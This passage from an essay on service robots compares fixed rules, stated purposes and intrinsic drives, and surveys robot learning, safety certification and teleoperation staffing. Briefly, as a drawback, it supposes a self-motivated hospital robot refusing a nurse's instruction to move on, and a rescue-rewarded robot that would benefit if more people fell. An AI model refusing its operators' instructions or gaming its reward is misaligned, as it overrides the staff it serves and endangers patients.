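| Patient lying on the floor | Stops, alerts, stays | Does the same, and tries another nurse if nobody answers | Does the same, if the drive outweighs the delivery |
| Patient slumped in a chair, grey and sweating | Drives past | Probably raises the alarm | Probably raises the alarm |
| Physiotherapist exercising with a patient on a mat | Raises a false alarm | Probably asks, then leaves | May stay to help |
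| Nurse arrives and sends the robot on with the blood | Leaves | Leaves | May refuse to go |

The fixed rule works well in the original case. A hospital can test it with a volunteer on the floor and know what the robot will do next time. The rule fails when the emergency differs from the one it describes. For example, "stay" is a bad instruction if the robot is blocking the resuscitation team.

A broad purpose covers the man in the chair, and a robot using a current language model could probably understand his situation. But it will sometimes misjudge. It might bother every patient who sits down to rest, or try to lift someone with a broken hip. The hospital would have to set limits, such as never moving a patient, and say whether the patient or the delivery comes first when both are urgent. It would also have to test whether the robot misses chances to help and whether it intervenes unnecessarily.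 *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that offer help, scores these two errors separately and uses people who are just reading or chatting as controls.

The one advantage of giving a robot its own drive is that it might help in situations that no rule or stated purpose covered. A courier robot told only to deliver blood would have no reason to stop and help someone. But the hospital can get the same help by adding one sentence to the robot's instructions, without what the last row of the table describes. The drive also has to be exactly right. A robot rewarded for rescuing people, rather than for people being safe, would earn more reward if more people fell.

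All three robots must detect the patient before they can help. The Spanish patrol robot was explicitly instructed to report falls but failed to detect a staff member lying on the floor in front of it. Fortune reports that when an ElliQ user in New York fell in her television room, the robot phoned her neighbour because she called out to it. A better motive would not have helped the robot respond if she had been unconscious and unable to call out.

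### Whether a companion needs wants of its own

A defender of self-motivation can accept all this and reply that friendship is different from first aid. Friends have their own wants and opinions, need favours and sometimes would rather do something else, and their company is worth having partly because they choose to give it. On this view, a companion that exists only to serve will eventually bore its owner, however well it times its remarks.

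Some of what users did supports this. ElliQ's early testers answered its questions and then asked them back ("I slept well, how about you?"), so the company wrote more replies to make the exchanges feel mutual. SYMPARTNER's owners enjoyed looking after it. However, Hobbit's designers built it so that robot and owner would care for each other, but the owners didn't perceive any reciprocity. The robot's breakdowns may have undermined that test. No trial has used a reliable enough robot for long enough to show whether people tire of a companion without wants.

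One reply is that simulated wants deceive people. A robot that says it missed its owner is saying something false, and a person with dementia may not be able to recognize that. ElliQ's makers try to limit this by having it joke that it lives on electricity. But real drives of the kind researchers now build wouldn't make the robot honest either. A robot motivated by novelty or learning progress acts to improve its predictions, and it would be misleading to present that as affection. It would also be a poor companion for someone who tells the same story every afternoon, because its interest would fade, as courier B's did in familiar corridors. A drive for the owner's wellbeing wouldn't fade like this, but it is very close to a purpose that people could simply give the robot.

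BOCCO emo avoids part of the problem because people reply through it. Participants said the human replies made the conversations feel authentic, and some were glad to hear from their grandchildren through the robot. The operators worked in shifts, though, so a participant might talk to a familiar operator one night and a stranger the next.

A separate worry is that the more successful a companion robot is, the more attached its owner becomes. Most of SYMPARTNER's testers had formed a personal relationship with the robot by the time the team removed it on the seventh day. Owners can lose a commercial companion just as suddenly if a public programme ends or the maker goes out of business. If the robot also seemed to want to stay, its owner might feel that she was abandoning it, and might find it hard to switch off even if she no longer enjoyed it.

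## Learning after deployment

ElliQ, the tabletop companion, learns how many suggestions a day its owner likes and at what hours. This is learning after deployment, but it will never give ElliQ any new abilities. At least four different processes in working robots are called learning, and they differ most in who decides what the robot can do afterwards.

| Kind of learning | What changes | Who controls it |
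|---|---|---|
| Setup for a site | The map, the destinations, the forbidden areas | Installers and staff, mostly before work starts |
| Adaptation to routines | Estimates inside a fixed program, such as how long a corridor takes at noon | The robot, within options that people listed |
| Fleet learning | A model that all the robots share | The maker, which chooses the data and releases the updates |
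| Open-ended exploration | The robot's skills, and often its goals | The robot, following a drive that its designers chose |

People do most of the setup, as the team in Tartu did when it mapped the hospital. A robot that adapts logs the result of each attempt, and its program uses the log to choose better next time. Fleet learning pools the logs of many robots, so a robot can get better at handling a kind of door that only other robots have encountered. In open-ended exploration, the robot uses intrinsic motivation to choose what to try next.

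### What the STRANDS robots learned

The best record of adaptation comes from STRANDS, a European research project that ran robots in a Vienna care home and a security company's office in England in 2014 and 2015. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2017) reports that the robots ran for a combined 104 days and covered 116 km over four deployments. The longest run lasted 28 days. These durations measure when a robot was available, but it spent between 18% and 54% of its permitted hours doing tasks. A run ended only when the robot broke down for good or needed an expert, so passers-by could push it free any number of times without ending the run.

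Hawes and colleagues start from the same premise as the argument for self-motivated robots, that nobody can anticipate every situation a service robot will meet. They first gave their robots a list of fallbacks. A robot that couldn't find a path waited and tried again, then reversed the way it had come, then asked for help. In 2015 the robots made 2,288 recovery attempts over 68 km, and 900 worked. The fallbacks kept the robots running for weeks but didn't prevent further failures.

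Hawes and colleagues drew a network of places and connections by hand on top of each robot's map and marked some areas as forbidden. Each time a robot drove along a connection, it logged how long the trip took and whether it got through. From these logs it learned to predict which connections would be quick and passable at a given hour, and it planned its route accordingly. The team says this made the robots avoid places where they had failed before, which is plausible, but doesn't report how many failures it prevented.

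To learn how people moved, the office robot recorded 42,850 walking paths and sorted a selection of them each night into typical movements, such as going up to a desk. If somebody moved in an unusual way, the robot went over and asked for an identity card. To react in time, it had to recognise a movement from the first fifth of the path. Its accuracy at this rose from 0.29 with one week of data to 0.53 with five weeks, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it was still often wrong.

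In the care home, one of the robot's jobs was to offer the weather, the news, the lunch menu and a photo album on a touchscreen. It had to learn when and where people wanted them. Hanheide, Hebesberger and Krajník, in *The When, Where, and How*, describe a later deployment in the same home in 2016, which the 104 days don't include. At each of 14 places that the team had chosen, the robot estimated the probability *p* that somebody would use the screen at a given time. It updated the estimate after every stay, which normally lasted ten minutes, and looked for daily and weekly rhythms. To plan the next day, it gave each place and time a score:

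*u* = *ε* × *h*(*p*) + (1 − *ε*) × *p*

Here *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures the robot's uncertainty. It is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the robot becomes sure either way. The engineers set *ε*, the weight given to learning relative to being used.

Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance of finding a user in the cafeteria and a 50% chance in a corridor. With *ε* at 0.5, the cafeteria scores 0.68 and the corridor 0.75, so the robot favours the corridor, where it will learn more. With *ε* at 0.2, the scores are 0.81 and 0.60, so it favours the cafeteria.

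The first half of the formula is a form of curiosity because it rewards the robot for reducing its own uncertainty. Intrinsic motivation has therefore already been useful to a robot in a real care home. But people chose the service, the 14 places and the weight given to curiosity, and they could have switched the curiosity off by setting *ε* to zero. The robot was still far from needing goals of its own.

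Over 43 working days the robot offered its screen 1,770 times, and somebody used it 760 times, or 43%. The daily success rate rose by more than chance would explain. Hanheide and colleagues conclude that learning made the service more useful, but they did not compare it with a robot on a fixed schedule. Most people in the home already knew the robot from earlier years, so novelty was probably not the cause, but they may have used it more as they got used to having it back.

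A fixed schedule might also have done well. Staff could have suggested the most successful place, which was beside the lifts, where people were probably waiting anyway and used the screen on 68% of the robot's visits. Hanheide and colleagues reply that drawing up a detailed schedule by hand takes time and that habits change, which is a fair reason for letting the robot do it. The team later tested more than 50 scheduling methods in a simulation based on the robot's data, and found that a better scoring formula, combined with allowing for travel time, could double the number of potential users. The robot could not have made that improvement itself, because its learning changed only the estimates, not the formula.

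Learning couldn't fix the robot's screen either. The team asked 13 residents without severe dementia to look up the residents' lunch menu, and only two managed it within 90 seconds, one of them with a hint. A robot that stands in the right place is of limited use to people who can't find the menu, and fixing that required people to redesign the screen.

### Moxi 2.0 and learning from a fleet

Adaptation starts from scratch in each building. Fleet learning avoids this, and the Astribot Team's *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) explains how a robot maker can do it. Astribot first trains a model to imitate people's demonstrations of a task. The robot then does the task by itself, and people correct it when it goes wrong. These runs include events missing from the demonstrations, such as a dropped object or a movement the robot keeps repeating to no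 effect.

A second model estimates whether each short stretch of movement brought the task closer to completion, and the software labels the stretch good or poor. Engineers retrain the main model on all the runs and their labels so that, in use, it produces the kind of movement labelled good. Human corrections don't automatically count as good, and the team reviews the data before training. People choose the task, correct the robot, select the data and decide when to install the result.

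Diligent Robotics (2026) describes a similar cycle for Moxi 2.0, the hospital delivery robot it began rolling out in August 2026. The company says it trains a shared "World Model" in the cloud on the fleet's experience and sends it back to the robots as software updates. The robots make their driving and safety decisions on board, so they can finish a delivery without a network connection.

The figures in the announcement describe the hardware. Moxi 2.0 has ten times the computing power of the first model, processes what it senses 10 to 15 times faster, runs for up to nine hours and charges 30% faster. Diligent Robotics promises that the learning will bring better navigation and "improved autonomy and recovery" but gives no measurements. The 40,000 deliveries at Children's Hospital Los Angeles don't show whether it does, because the hospital was only starting to receive the new model and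 the old one must have made nearly all of them.

A hospital could check whether a robot had learned from the fleet by counting how often staff had to help it per hundred deliveries, before and after an update that changed only the software. Moxi 2.0 introduced a new computer, new sensors and a new model at once, so even a sharp fall in interventions wouldn't show that the robot had learned anything from the fleet.

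Diligent also says that Moxi 2.0 works from the first day without changes to the building. That would greatly help a hospital like ChristianaCare, whose staff walked the whole campus to find doors that closed too early. But the improvement would be in setup, and it might result as much from a fast computer as from the learning.

### Exploration without a task

Experiments on open-ended learning are much further from hospital conditions. The hardest published test is the REAL competition, which is loosely based on a robot tidying a kitchen. A simulated arm stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects (a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle). It explores for nearly 21 hours of simulated time with no task, no reward and nobody to put the objects back. The organisers then test it on 50 new tasks. In each, it gets a picture of where the objects should be and has 50 seconds to move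 them there.

An object exactly in place scores 1, and one 10 cm away scores 0.25. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) presented the first systems to score better than chance. When working from camera images and controlling its own joints, the best system scored 0.149 with a single object, compared with 0.038 for random movements. A robot that always left the object 14 cm from its target would get the same score. The best system learned to push objects off the shelf but not onto it, and it never learned to grasp.

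The system did better when the researchers gave it a ready-made pushing movement, scoring 0.234 compared with 0.021 for random movements. This movement worked only on the tabletop, so the system could not do tasks that involved the shelf. A version without intrinsic motivation scored 0.095 with two objects, compared with 0.060 for random movements.

The competition also gives a rough measure of what intrinsic motivation adds. In the simpler version of the system, the arm moved at random, and about one movement in six shifted the object. The fuller version learned to predict which movements would change something and chose those more often. By the end, about half its movements shifted the object. Yet it scored only slightly higher than the simpler version, at 0.234 versus 0.222 with the ready-made push and 0.149 versus 0.139 without it.

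Cartoni and Montella's team found that the simpler system had gained most of its ability in the first 2,000 movements, so more movements of the same kind didn't help much. It needed more precise movements, or ones that could lift an object onto the shelf. As they point out, faster exploration would still save a real robot a lot of time, but the result gives little support for using curiosity as the main source of a robot's skills. However, the result is old by the standards of robot learning, and a better curiosity signal might do more.

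In their 2025 experiment, Cartoni and colleagues directed a simulated arm's exploration by giving it a purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects. Red, green and blue cubes and two boxes surrounded the arm, one cube of each colour. A language model identified which of these objects the purpose referred to, and the software started the arm close to one of them. The arm then explored, rewarded equally for finding something its predictions disagreed about, getting within 15 cm of the chosen cube and lifting it by 5 cm.

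The team set 24 goals, which included reaching for cubes, pushing them and placing them in boxes. The arm learned to put the chosen cube in a box, which two methods of unfocused exploration had not begun to learn. This is a clear advance on REAL, where no system picked anything up. But two-thirds of the reward came from what people had specified, and rewarding the arm for lifting a cube helps it a lot in learning to put the cube in a box. The team answers that the arm also learned to push and place cubes, for which it got no direct reward. Each version of the new method had only three training runs, and a push counted as a success if the cube ended within 15 cm of its target, which is less precise than a nurse would expect when asking a robot to put a cup within reach.

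Both experiments leave out nearly everything that makes service work hard. Nobody walks past the table, nothing on it can break, and an arm that fails can try again.

### Breadth from pretrained models

Meanwhile, pretraining has made robots much more versatile. A pretrained robot model learns first from a huge and varied collection of data, then from examples of the jobs it will do. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, used this method to build a robot that worked for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in.

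The method is essentially imitation. Engineers adjust the model to make the movements in its training examples as probable as possible, given the camera images and an instruction. When it runs, the model first generates a short subtask, such as picking up the plate, and then generates the movements. This leaves much of how the task is done to the model, but the person who asked for a clean kitchen still sets the goal.

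Surprisingly little of the data showed robots doing housework. Black and colleagues collected about 400 hours from mobile robots in homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web. A robot could deal with much of the variation in the new kitchens by learning from other people's data beforehand.

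In September 2026 the humanoid company Figure ran a larger test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes near San Francisco. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that the robot had to tidy away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed or fold towels. It had been trained on these three jobs with data from other places, but the rooms and objects in the test were absent from that training. It got no credit for a partial result, and a trial failed if a person had to intervene for safety even once.

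爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. With the same task data but without pretraining on Figure's collection of human behaviour, the same robot succeeded in only 9%. Figure tested its own product, but the comparison is unusually clean because only the pretraining changed. A robot that fails nearly half the time is not ready to work alone in a care home. Even so, pretraining multiplied the success rate by about six, while intrinsic motivation barely changed the scores in REAL. The two tests are too different to compare directly.

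Sunday Robotics makes a stronger claim for a narrower job, reporting over 99% success at folding laundry in unfamiliar homes (IT之家, *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%*, 2026). Volunteers first do chores in gloves fitted with sensors, and the robot learns the movements from the recordings. It then practises by itself on the company's test rigs and corrects its errors. This practice is the closest any of these products comes to exploration, but it happens before deployment and is aimed at chores that people want done.

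General-purpose language models have recently started to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several of them a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

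The average hides large differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. Artificial Analysis also found that every model could walk the robot to a goal. Yet in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The models could get around well but could not reliably handle household objects. Similarly, the jobs service robots do today largely depend on getting around, while the jobs care homes would like them to do require handling such objects.

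On real robots the scores are lower but rising fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the company XDOF in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a pair of robot arms through 16 tasks, with 30 tries at each. It succeeded in 41.2% of tries, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

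Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the top language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on another set of real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. If progress continues for a year at its pace since September 2026, the firm expects nine in ten tasks to be completed, each in about three minutes and for $12. At the slower pace of the last two years, it expects a quarter to be completed. $115 is too much for a restaurant to pay to have a table cleared, but a buyer choosing a robot for the next five years should not assume that price is fixed.

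Hardly any of this breadth comes from self-motivation, according to the published accounts. Black and colleagues' robot learned by imitation, and Figure's gain came from recordings of people. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the method for household skills in general as "all learning from demonstration". Playground suspects that training aimed specifically at robots gave the newest language models their lead, because they control robots far better than their coding ability would predict. In the humanoid test, the model practiced an assigned task and did not choose the next one.

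A defender of self-motivation could object that this breadth comes from human exploration. People learned to fold towels partly by playing with cloth as children, and the robot copies the result. This is a good point, and it suggests that curiosity may still be needed where the robot has nothing to copy. Nobody has recordings of how a washcloth feels through a robot's fingers, and a robot with an unusual body has no one to imitate. But this is compatible with Drexler's proposal to use curiosity only in training, for instance on a test rig like Sunday Robotics', and to deliver the finished skill.

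Pretraining may also reduce the need for learning on site. Figure's earlier model had to train on data from the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate in 30 homes it had never seen, with half as much of this adaptation data. If that trend continues, robots will have less to learn on arrival, though they will still have to learn residents' habits, such as who sleeps late.

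### Certifying a machine that changes itself

A safety test applies to the robot as it was when tested. Suppose a care home wants 95% confidence that its robot will bump into a resident less than once in 10,000 encounters. The robot must complete about 30,000 encounters without a bump, which takes 300 days at 100 encounters a day. If nightly learning changes how the robot moves, earlier encounters become weaker evidence of its current safety. If the robots in a fleet learn separately, encounters with one also become weaker evidence about the others.

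The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has special provisions for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is intended to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Where self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person in the way, the maker can't certify that system alone and an independent body has to assess it.

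STRANDS-style adaptation fits these rules fairly easily. Learning changed where the Vienna robot stood, but it did not alter the obstacle sensors or the bumper, which cut power to the wheels when pressed. Fleet learning also fits, as long as the maker tests each version before releasing it. One test then covers every robot running that version, and the maker can go back to the old one if something goes wrong.

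Open-ended exploration is much harder to reconcile with the regulation. A maker can't assess the intended evolution of a robot designed to acquire skills that nobody listed in advance. A robot that learns without an assigned task also has no defined task to stay within. Giving it a purpose would help, but an instruction to learn to manipulate blue objects would still allow many actions, including breaking a blue vase.

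The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, leaves more room for learning. Its 2014 edition, which ISO has since worked on extending to service robots in general, requires that a robot's wrong decisions not cause an unacceptable risk of harm. A maker can meet this requirement by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting what a wrong one can do. The second approach suits a learning robot because limits such as a speed cap, a force limit on the arm and a locked door to the medicine room can stay fixed while the robot's behaviour changes. Astribot's software works partly like this, with fixed checks on authorisation and readiness before any movement and a stop command that doesn't depend on which version of the model is running.

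Limits of this kind are enough for a cart, but a robot that washes people needs a force limit so high that it could still hurt somebody with fragile bones. The maker of such a robot would have to show that the robot's decisions are themselves reliable, and would have good reason to stop it learning before the tests begin.

Language models may make some learning easier to inspect. In Artificial Analysis's test, a model recorded everything it learned from practice in notes and code, which an engineer could read and approve before the robot used them, whereas nobody can read the changed numbers in a neural network that way. This review would be slow, and an engineer can misjudge code. The models are also slow, and *Robot-Use Agents* warns that they may be less reliable than established robot software where safety is at stake. A hospital might therefore let a language model write new delivery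 routines overnight for somebody to check in the morning, and leave the emergency stop to a fixed program.

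## Teleoperation and other human help

A robot that has never learned to get past a linen trolley can still deliver medicines if somebody helps it. Owners of service robots routinely rely on such help from staff in the building or from teleoperators. This matters to the dispute about self-motivation because people can handle many situations that no engineer foresaw. But human help can replace a robot's own abilities only if one person can look after enough robots and the people who give and receive the help find it acceptable.

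### From a tap on a screen to full control

Approving a robot's choice takes the least human effort. A robot that finds a corridor blocked could propose a longer route and wait for somebody to tap "yes", as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The robot has to notice the problem and work out a solution, so approval only suits problems that its software already covers.

To set a waypoint, a person marks a spot on the robot's map where it should go, and the robot plans the route and avoids obstacles. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that entered an underground exploration contest with several robots and the one human supervisor that the rules allowed. The engineers had planned for very little human involvement, but in the field the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The engineers later added a joystick, as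 well as waypoints so that the supervisor could send a robot to take a closer look.

When a robot gets stuck, a person can use a joystick to steer it around the obstacle for a minute or two and then let it carry on alone. A robot that has lost its position may only need somebody to mark where it is on the map.

Under full remote control, an operator does the whole task through the robot and can do little else at the same time. A remote operator can also take over a conversation. Robohub's *Personalizing telepresence in service robots* (2016) describes OSHBot, which guided customers around a hardware shop in San Jose but had trouble with variants such as "lawn mower" and "lawnmower". When it got stuck, an employee at another shop could log in and help the customer.

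It is harder to rank how much effort a nearby worker spends moving an obstacle. Pushing a trolley aside takes seconds, but the worker has to stop what she is doing and walk to the robot. Some hospital staff ended up escorting the robot Moxi. A remote operator can't push the trolley unless the robot has a strong arm, so a building with good remote help still needs somebody on site.

### One remote rescue

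A robot has to detect that it is stuck before it can call for help. This is easy when, for example, someone has left a bed across a corridor, because the robot's planner can't find a path. A timer can also catch a robot that has stopped making progress. A robot that has lost its position is harder to catch, since it may keep driving down the wrong corridor. Its software should therefore keep checking how well the laser scan fits the map.

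The robot then stops, keeps its drawers locked and leaves its obstacle sensors on. It should avoid stopping where it would cause a new problem, such as in an elevator doorway. Next it sends a request with its position, an error code and preferably the last few seconds of video, so the operator doesn't have to guess what happened.

Cognicept Systems, the Singapore company that helped the hotel robot Relay, kept a team of operators on standby for requests for help. Communications of the ACM describes how an operator looked through the robot's cameras over a fast connection, then steered it clear or corrected its position. The video always reaches the operator slightly late. If the video and the command together take half a second, a robot moving at one metre a second travels half a metre before it responds. To allow for this, the operator can drive slowly or set a waypoint instead, and the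 robot's own sensors should still block any movement that would hit something.

If the operator sees a gap beside the bed, she drives the robot through it and hands back control. The robot's position estimate has to be right when she does, or the robot will call for help again at the next corner, so a careful operator watches it drive the first few metres. If there is no gap, she phones the ward and a nurse moves the bed.

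The network may also fail, so a robot should brake by itself if commands stop arriving during a rescue. Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) point out in *'I am both here and there'* that a lost connection leaves a remotely controlled robot stuck and its operator unable even to ask bystanders for help. The robot therefore needs a local fallback, such as showing passers-by a message or returning to the last place where it had a signal. It also needs to be able to leave an elevator unaided.

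### How many robots one person can help

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, credits the usual formula to Olsen and Goodrich (2003). Let *N* be the time a robot works between requests and *I* the time a person spends on each request. Every robot then goes through a cycle of length *N* + *I* and occupies the person for *I* of it. The number of robots whose turns fit into one cycle is

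fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N*/*I* + 1

In the formula *N*/*I* + 1, the 1 is the robot the person is helping, and *N*/*I* is the number of others she can help before the first one needs help again. The Spanish patrol robot raised an alarm every 87 minutes. If each rescue took 3 minutes, one person could look after at most 87/3 + 1 = 30 such robots.

Faster help raises the maximum number of robots per operator as much as a more reliable robot does. Cutting the rescue time to 90 seconds raises the maximum to 59, and so does doubling the time between requests to 174 minutes. A maker can therefore get this benefit without more execution autonomy, by giving the operator a screen that makes rescues faster.

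Experiments have found much lower numbers of robots per operator. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises a study by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated search robots, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that found eight to twelve. In *Plan or not* (2014), on remote search and rescue, fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate) was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. Search robots keep needing new goals from the operator, whereas a patrol robot already has its list of rooms and needs a person only when something goes wrong. One person can therefore help more robots remotely when the robots' job is narrow and repetitive.

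### When two robots call at once

The ceiling of 30 robots assumes that each request arrives just as the last one ends, but real requests overlap. If an operator has ten robots and one of them calls, she may already be helping one of the other nine. Each of those needs her for 3 minutes in every 90, so together they take up 27 of every 90 minutes, and she will be busy about 30% of the time when a new request arrives.

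The results for other numbers of robots come from a standard queueing model that engineers also use for a mechanic who looks after a row of machines. The average wait in the table includes requests that the operator answers at once.

| Robots per operator | Operator's time spent helping | Requests that find her busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 13% | under half a minute |
| 10 | 33% | 30% | 1.2 minutes |
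| 20 | 64% | 61% | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 88% | 87% | 12 minutes |

At the theoretical maximum number of robots per operator, a robot waits four times as long for help as the help takes. Ten robots per operator is more realistic if a stuck robot blocks a corridor, and twenty might work if it can wait out of the way.

The model assumes that the robots are alike and call for help at random and independently. It also assumes that the length of a rescue varies a lot around its average, and that the operator can solve every problem and never gets tired. The 3-minute figure is a guess. The 87-minute figure may also be misleading, because staff on the Spanish ward cleared the robot's path by hand, and a remote operator couldn't have moved some of those obstacles.

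The least realistic assumption is that robots need help independently of one another. If a broken elevator stops all ten robots at once, the last one waits 27 minutes for help, even if the robots call no more often than usual over the month. Busy hours also cause delays. If the corridors fill up at lunchtime and each robot calls every 29 minutes, the maximum per operator falls from 30 robots to fewer than 11, and an operator with ten has almost no time to spare.

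Sharing operators reduces the waits caused by requests that happen to overlap. If two operators share 20 robots, both are busy for only about 15% of requests, compared with about 30% when one operator handles ten robots alone. Sharing helps much less when one network fault stops all 20 robots.

### Rescue services for delivery robots

Companies such as Cognicept sell this sharing as a service. In 2019 Cognicept had 14 operators, and its first customer was Savioke, Relay's maker. Its chief executive, Michael Sayre, told Communications of the ACM that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one person fully occupied, so Savioke, with only 60 in hotels, couldn't justify hiring its own operators. If a rescue takes 3 minutes, his estimate means that each robot needed help about once every 15 to 25 hours. That is at least ten times as long as the patrol robot went without help, but the patrol robot's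 figure counts only hours on patrol, and a hotel robot may be idle for much of the day.

Sayre also predicted that his operators would reduce failure rates from around 25% in some cases to 1%. A robot that failed at one job in four but called for help only once every 15 to 25 hours would be making only one delivery every four to six hours, so the 25% probably refers to robots less reliable than Relay.

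Starship Technologies, which then had 200 delivery robots in service, used its own staff to operate them remotely because it regarded this as a highly skilled job. Helen Greiner, a cofounder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, warned that a company that outsources rescues no longer learns directly when its robots need help. Cognicept was already using failures of its customers' robots to train software that would try to solve problems before an operator got involved. A robot maker that hires such a service should therefore insist on access to the incident records, or its robots may keep getting stuck in the same places.

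### Telexistence's shelf-stocking robots

The Japanese company Telexistence uses remote help on a larger scale. Its robots restock drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, an extract from the news site Rest of World. Astro Robotics' job advert *Robot Operator* gives the number as "over 100", though the advert may be older. About 60 Astro Robotics employees in Manila watch the robots day and night. When a robot drops a can, an employee puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up.

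Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports that the robots falter about 4% of the time and that each operator manages up to 50. These figures conflict if the 4% is a share of working time, because one person could then handle only 25 robots (a fan-out of 1/0.04), and 50 would need two people's full attention.

The 4% could instead mean that restocking goes wrong for 4% of drinks. Telexistence estimates that a busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day, according to NVIDIA. That would mean 40 rescues a day in each busy store. Somebody with 50 such stores would face one every 43 seconds, which nobody could keep up. Fifty is probably the most one person watches when little is happening.

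As a rough check, 60 people working 40 hours a week can fill about 14 positions around the clock. If all of them are operators and each of 300 stores has one robot, each person on duty covers about 21 robots. That workload is plausible, but the work in those 21 stores still depends on one person.

Telexistence says it needs operators because some errors, such as a drink rolling over inside the shelf, are unpredictable and there are many ways to recover from them. This is good evidence that designers can't foresee everything, because restocking drinks is about as narrow as a robot's job can be. Telexistence handled these errors by adding a person with a headset, and the robots needed no goals of their own.

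### NEO, a home robot with operators on call

A home has far more variety than a shelf of drinks. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in *NEO Home Robot* that the robot will open doors, fetch items and turn off the lights by itself from the first day. The owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide NEO remotely through a chore it hasn't learned.

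1X claimed on its website that NEO "works autonomously by default" (The NESS, 2025). But The Wall Street Journal saw no autonomous actions when it tried the robot, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. In July 2026 the company showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. Engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely, according to a Wired interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026).

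1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) says customers ordered 10,000 NEO robots in five days. The factory was running by April 2026, but 1X was sending the first robots to its own staff to test at home. In early November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming", although 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised that it would reach homes before the end of the year. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* says 1X hasn't specified which functions will work without an operator at launch. The orders are evidence that people will buy a home robot that relies on remote help, but there isn't yet evidence that they will be happy with it.

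When an operator does the whole chore, the fan-out is 1. If each of those 10,000 robots had a two-hour session every week, 1X would need 500 full-time operators. The company plans to be able to make 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and one year's output at that rate would need 5,000 operators. If 1X is to grow as planned without hiring thousands of operators, NEO will have to do most chores alone.

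Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, thinks 1X should embrace teleoperation and let people work through its robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. He observed that nobody had shown a humanoid doing the laundry from start to finish, including emptying the pockets and treating the stains. Robots have improved since then, and Figure and Sunday Robotics have tested theirs folding laundry in unfamiliar homes, but folding is only one of the steps. Crowe's proposal would give care homes a useful robot before anyone automates the others. 1X treats help for older and disabled people as a later goal, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

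### Tokyo's avatar café

The robots in a Tokyo café do hardly anything by themselves, because the café's purpose is to give work to the people who control them. Ory Laboratory, which makes the OriHime robots, first tried the idea for ten working days in late 2018. *Avatar Work* (Takeuchi, Yamazaki and Yoshifuji, 2020) describes the ten "pilots", who had conditions such as spinal cord injury and ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Three controlled the robots with their eyes, two moved a computer mouse with the jaw, and five used their hands.

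The serving robot, OriHime-D, is 1.2 metres tall and has a top speed of 0.72 km/h, about a seventh of walking pace. Its main autonomous function is to follow a line on the floor to a place the pilot selects. Otherwise the pilot drives it, talks through it and presses buttons for ready-made gestures such as waving.

The permanent café opened in June 2021. Barbareschi and colleagues report that by 2023 it employed 65 disabled people in shifts of one to four hours. A full shift has seven pilots. Two greet guests and assign tables through small robots, three take orders and chat through robots on the tables, and two bring the drinks with large robots after staff on site put them on the tray.

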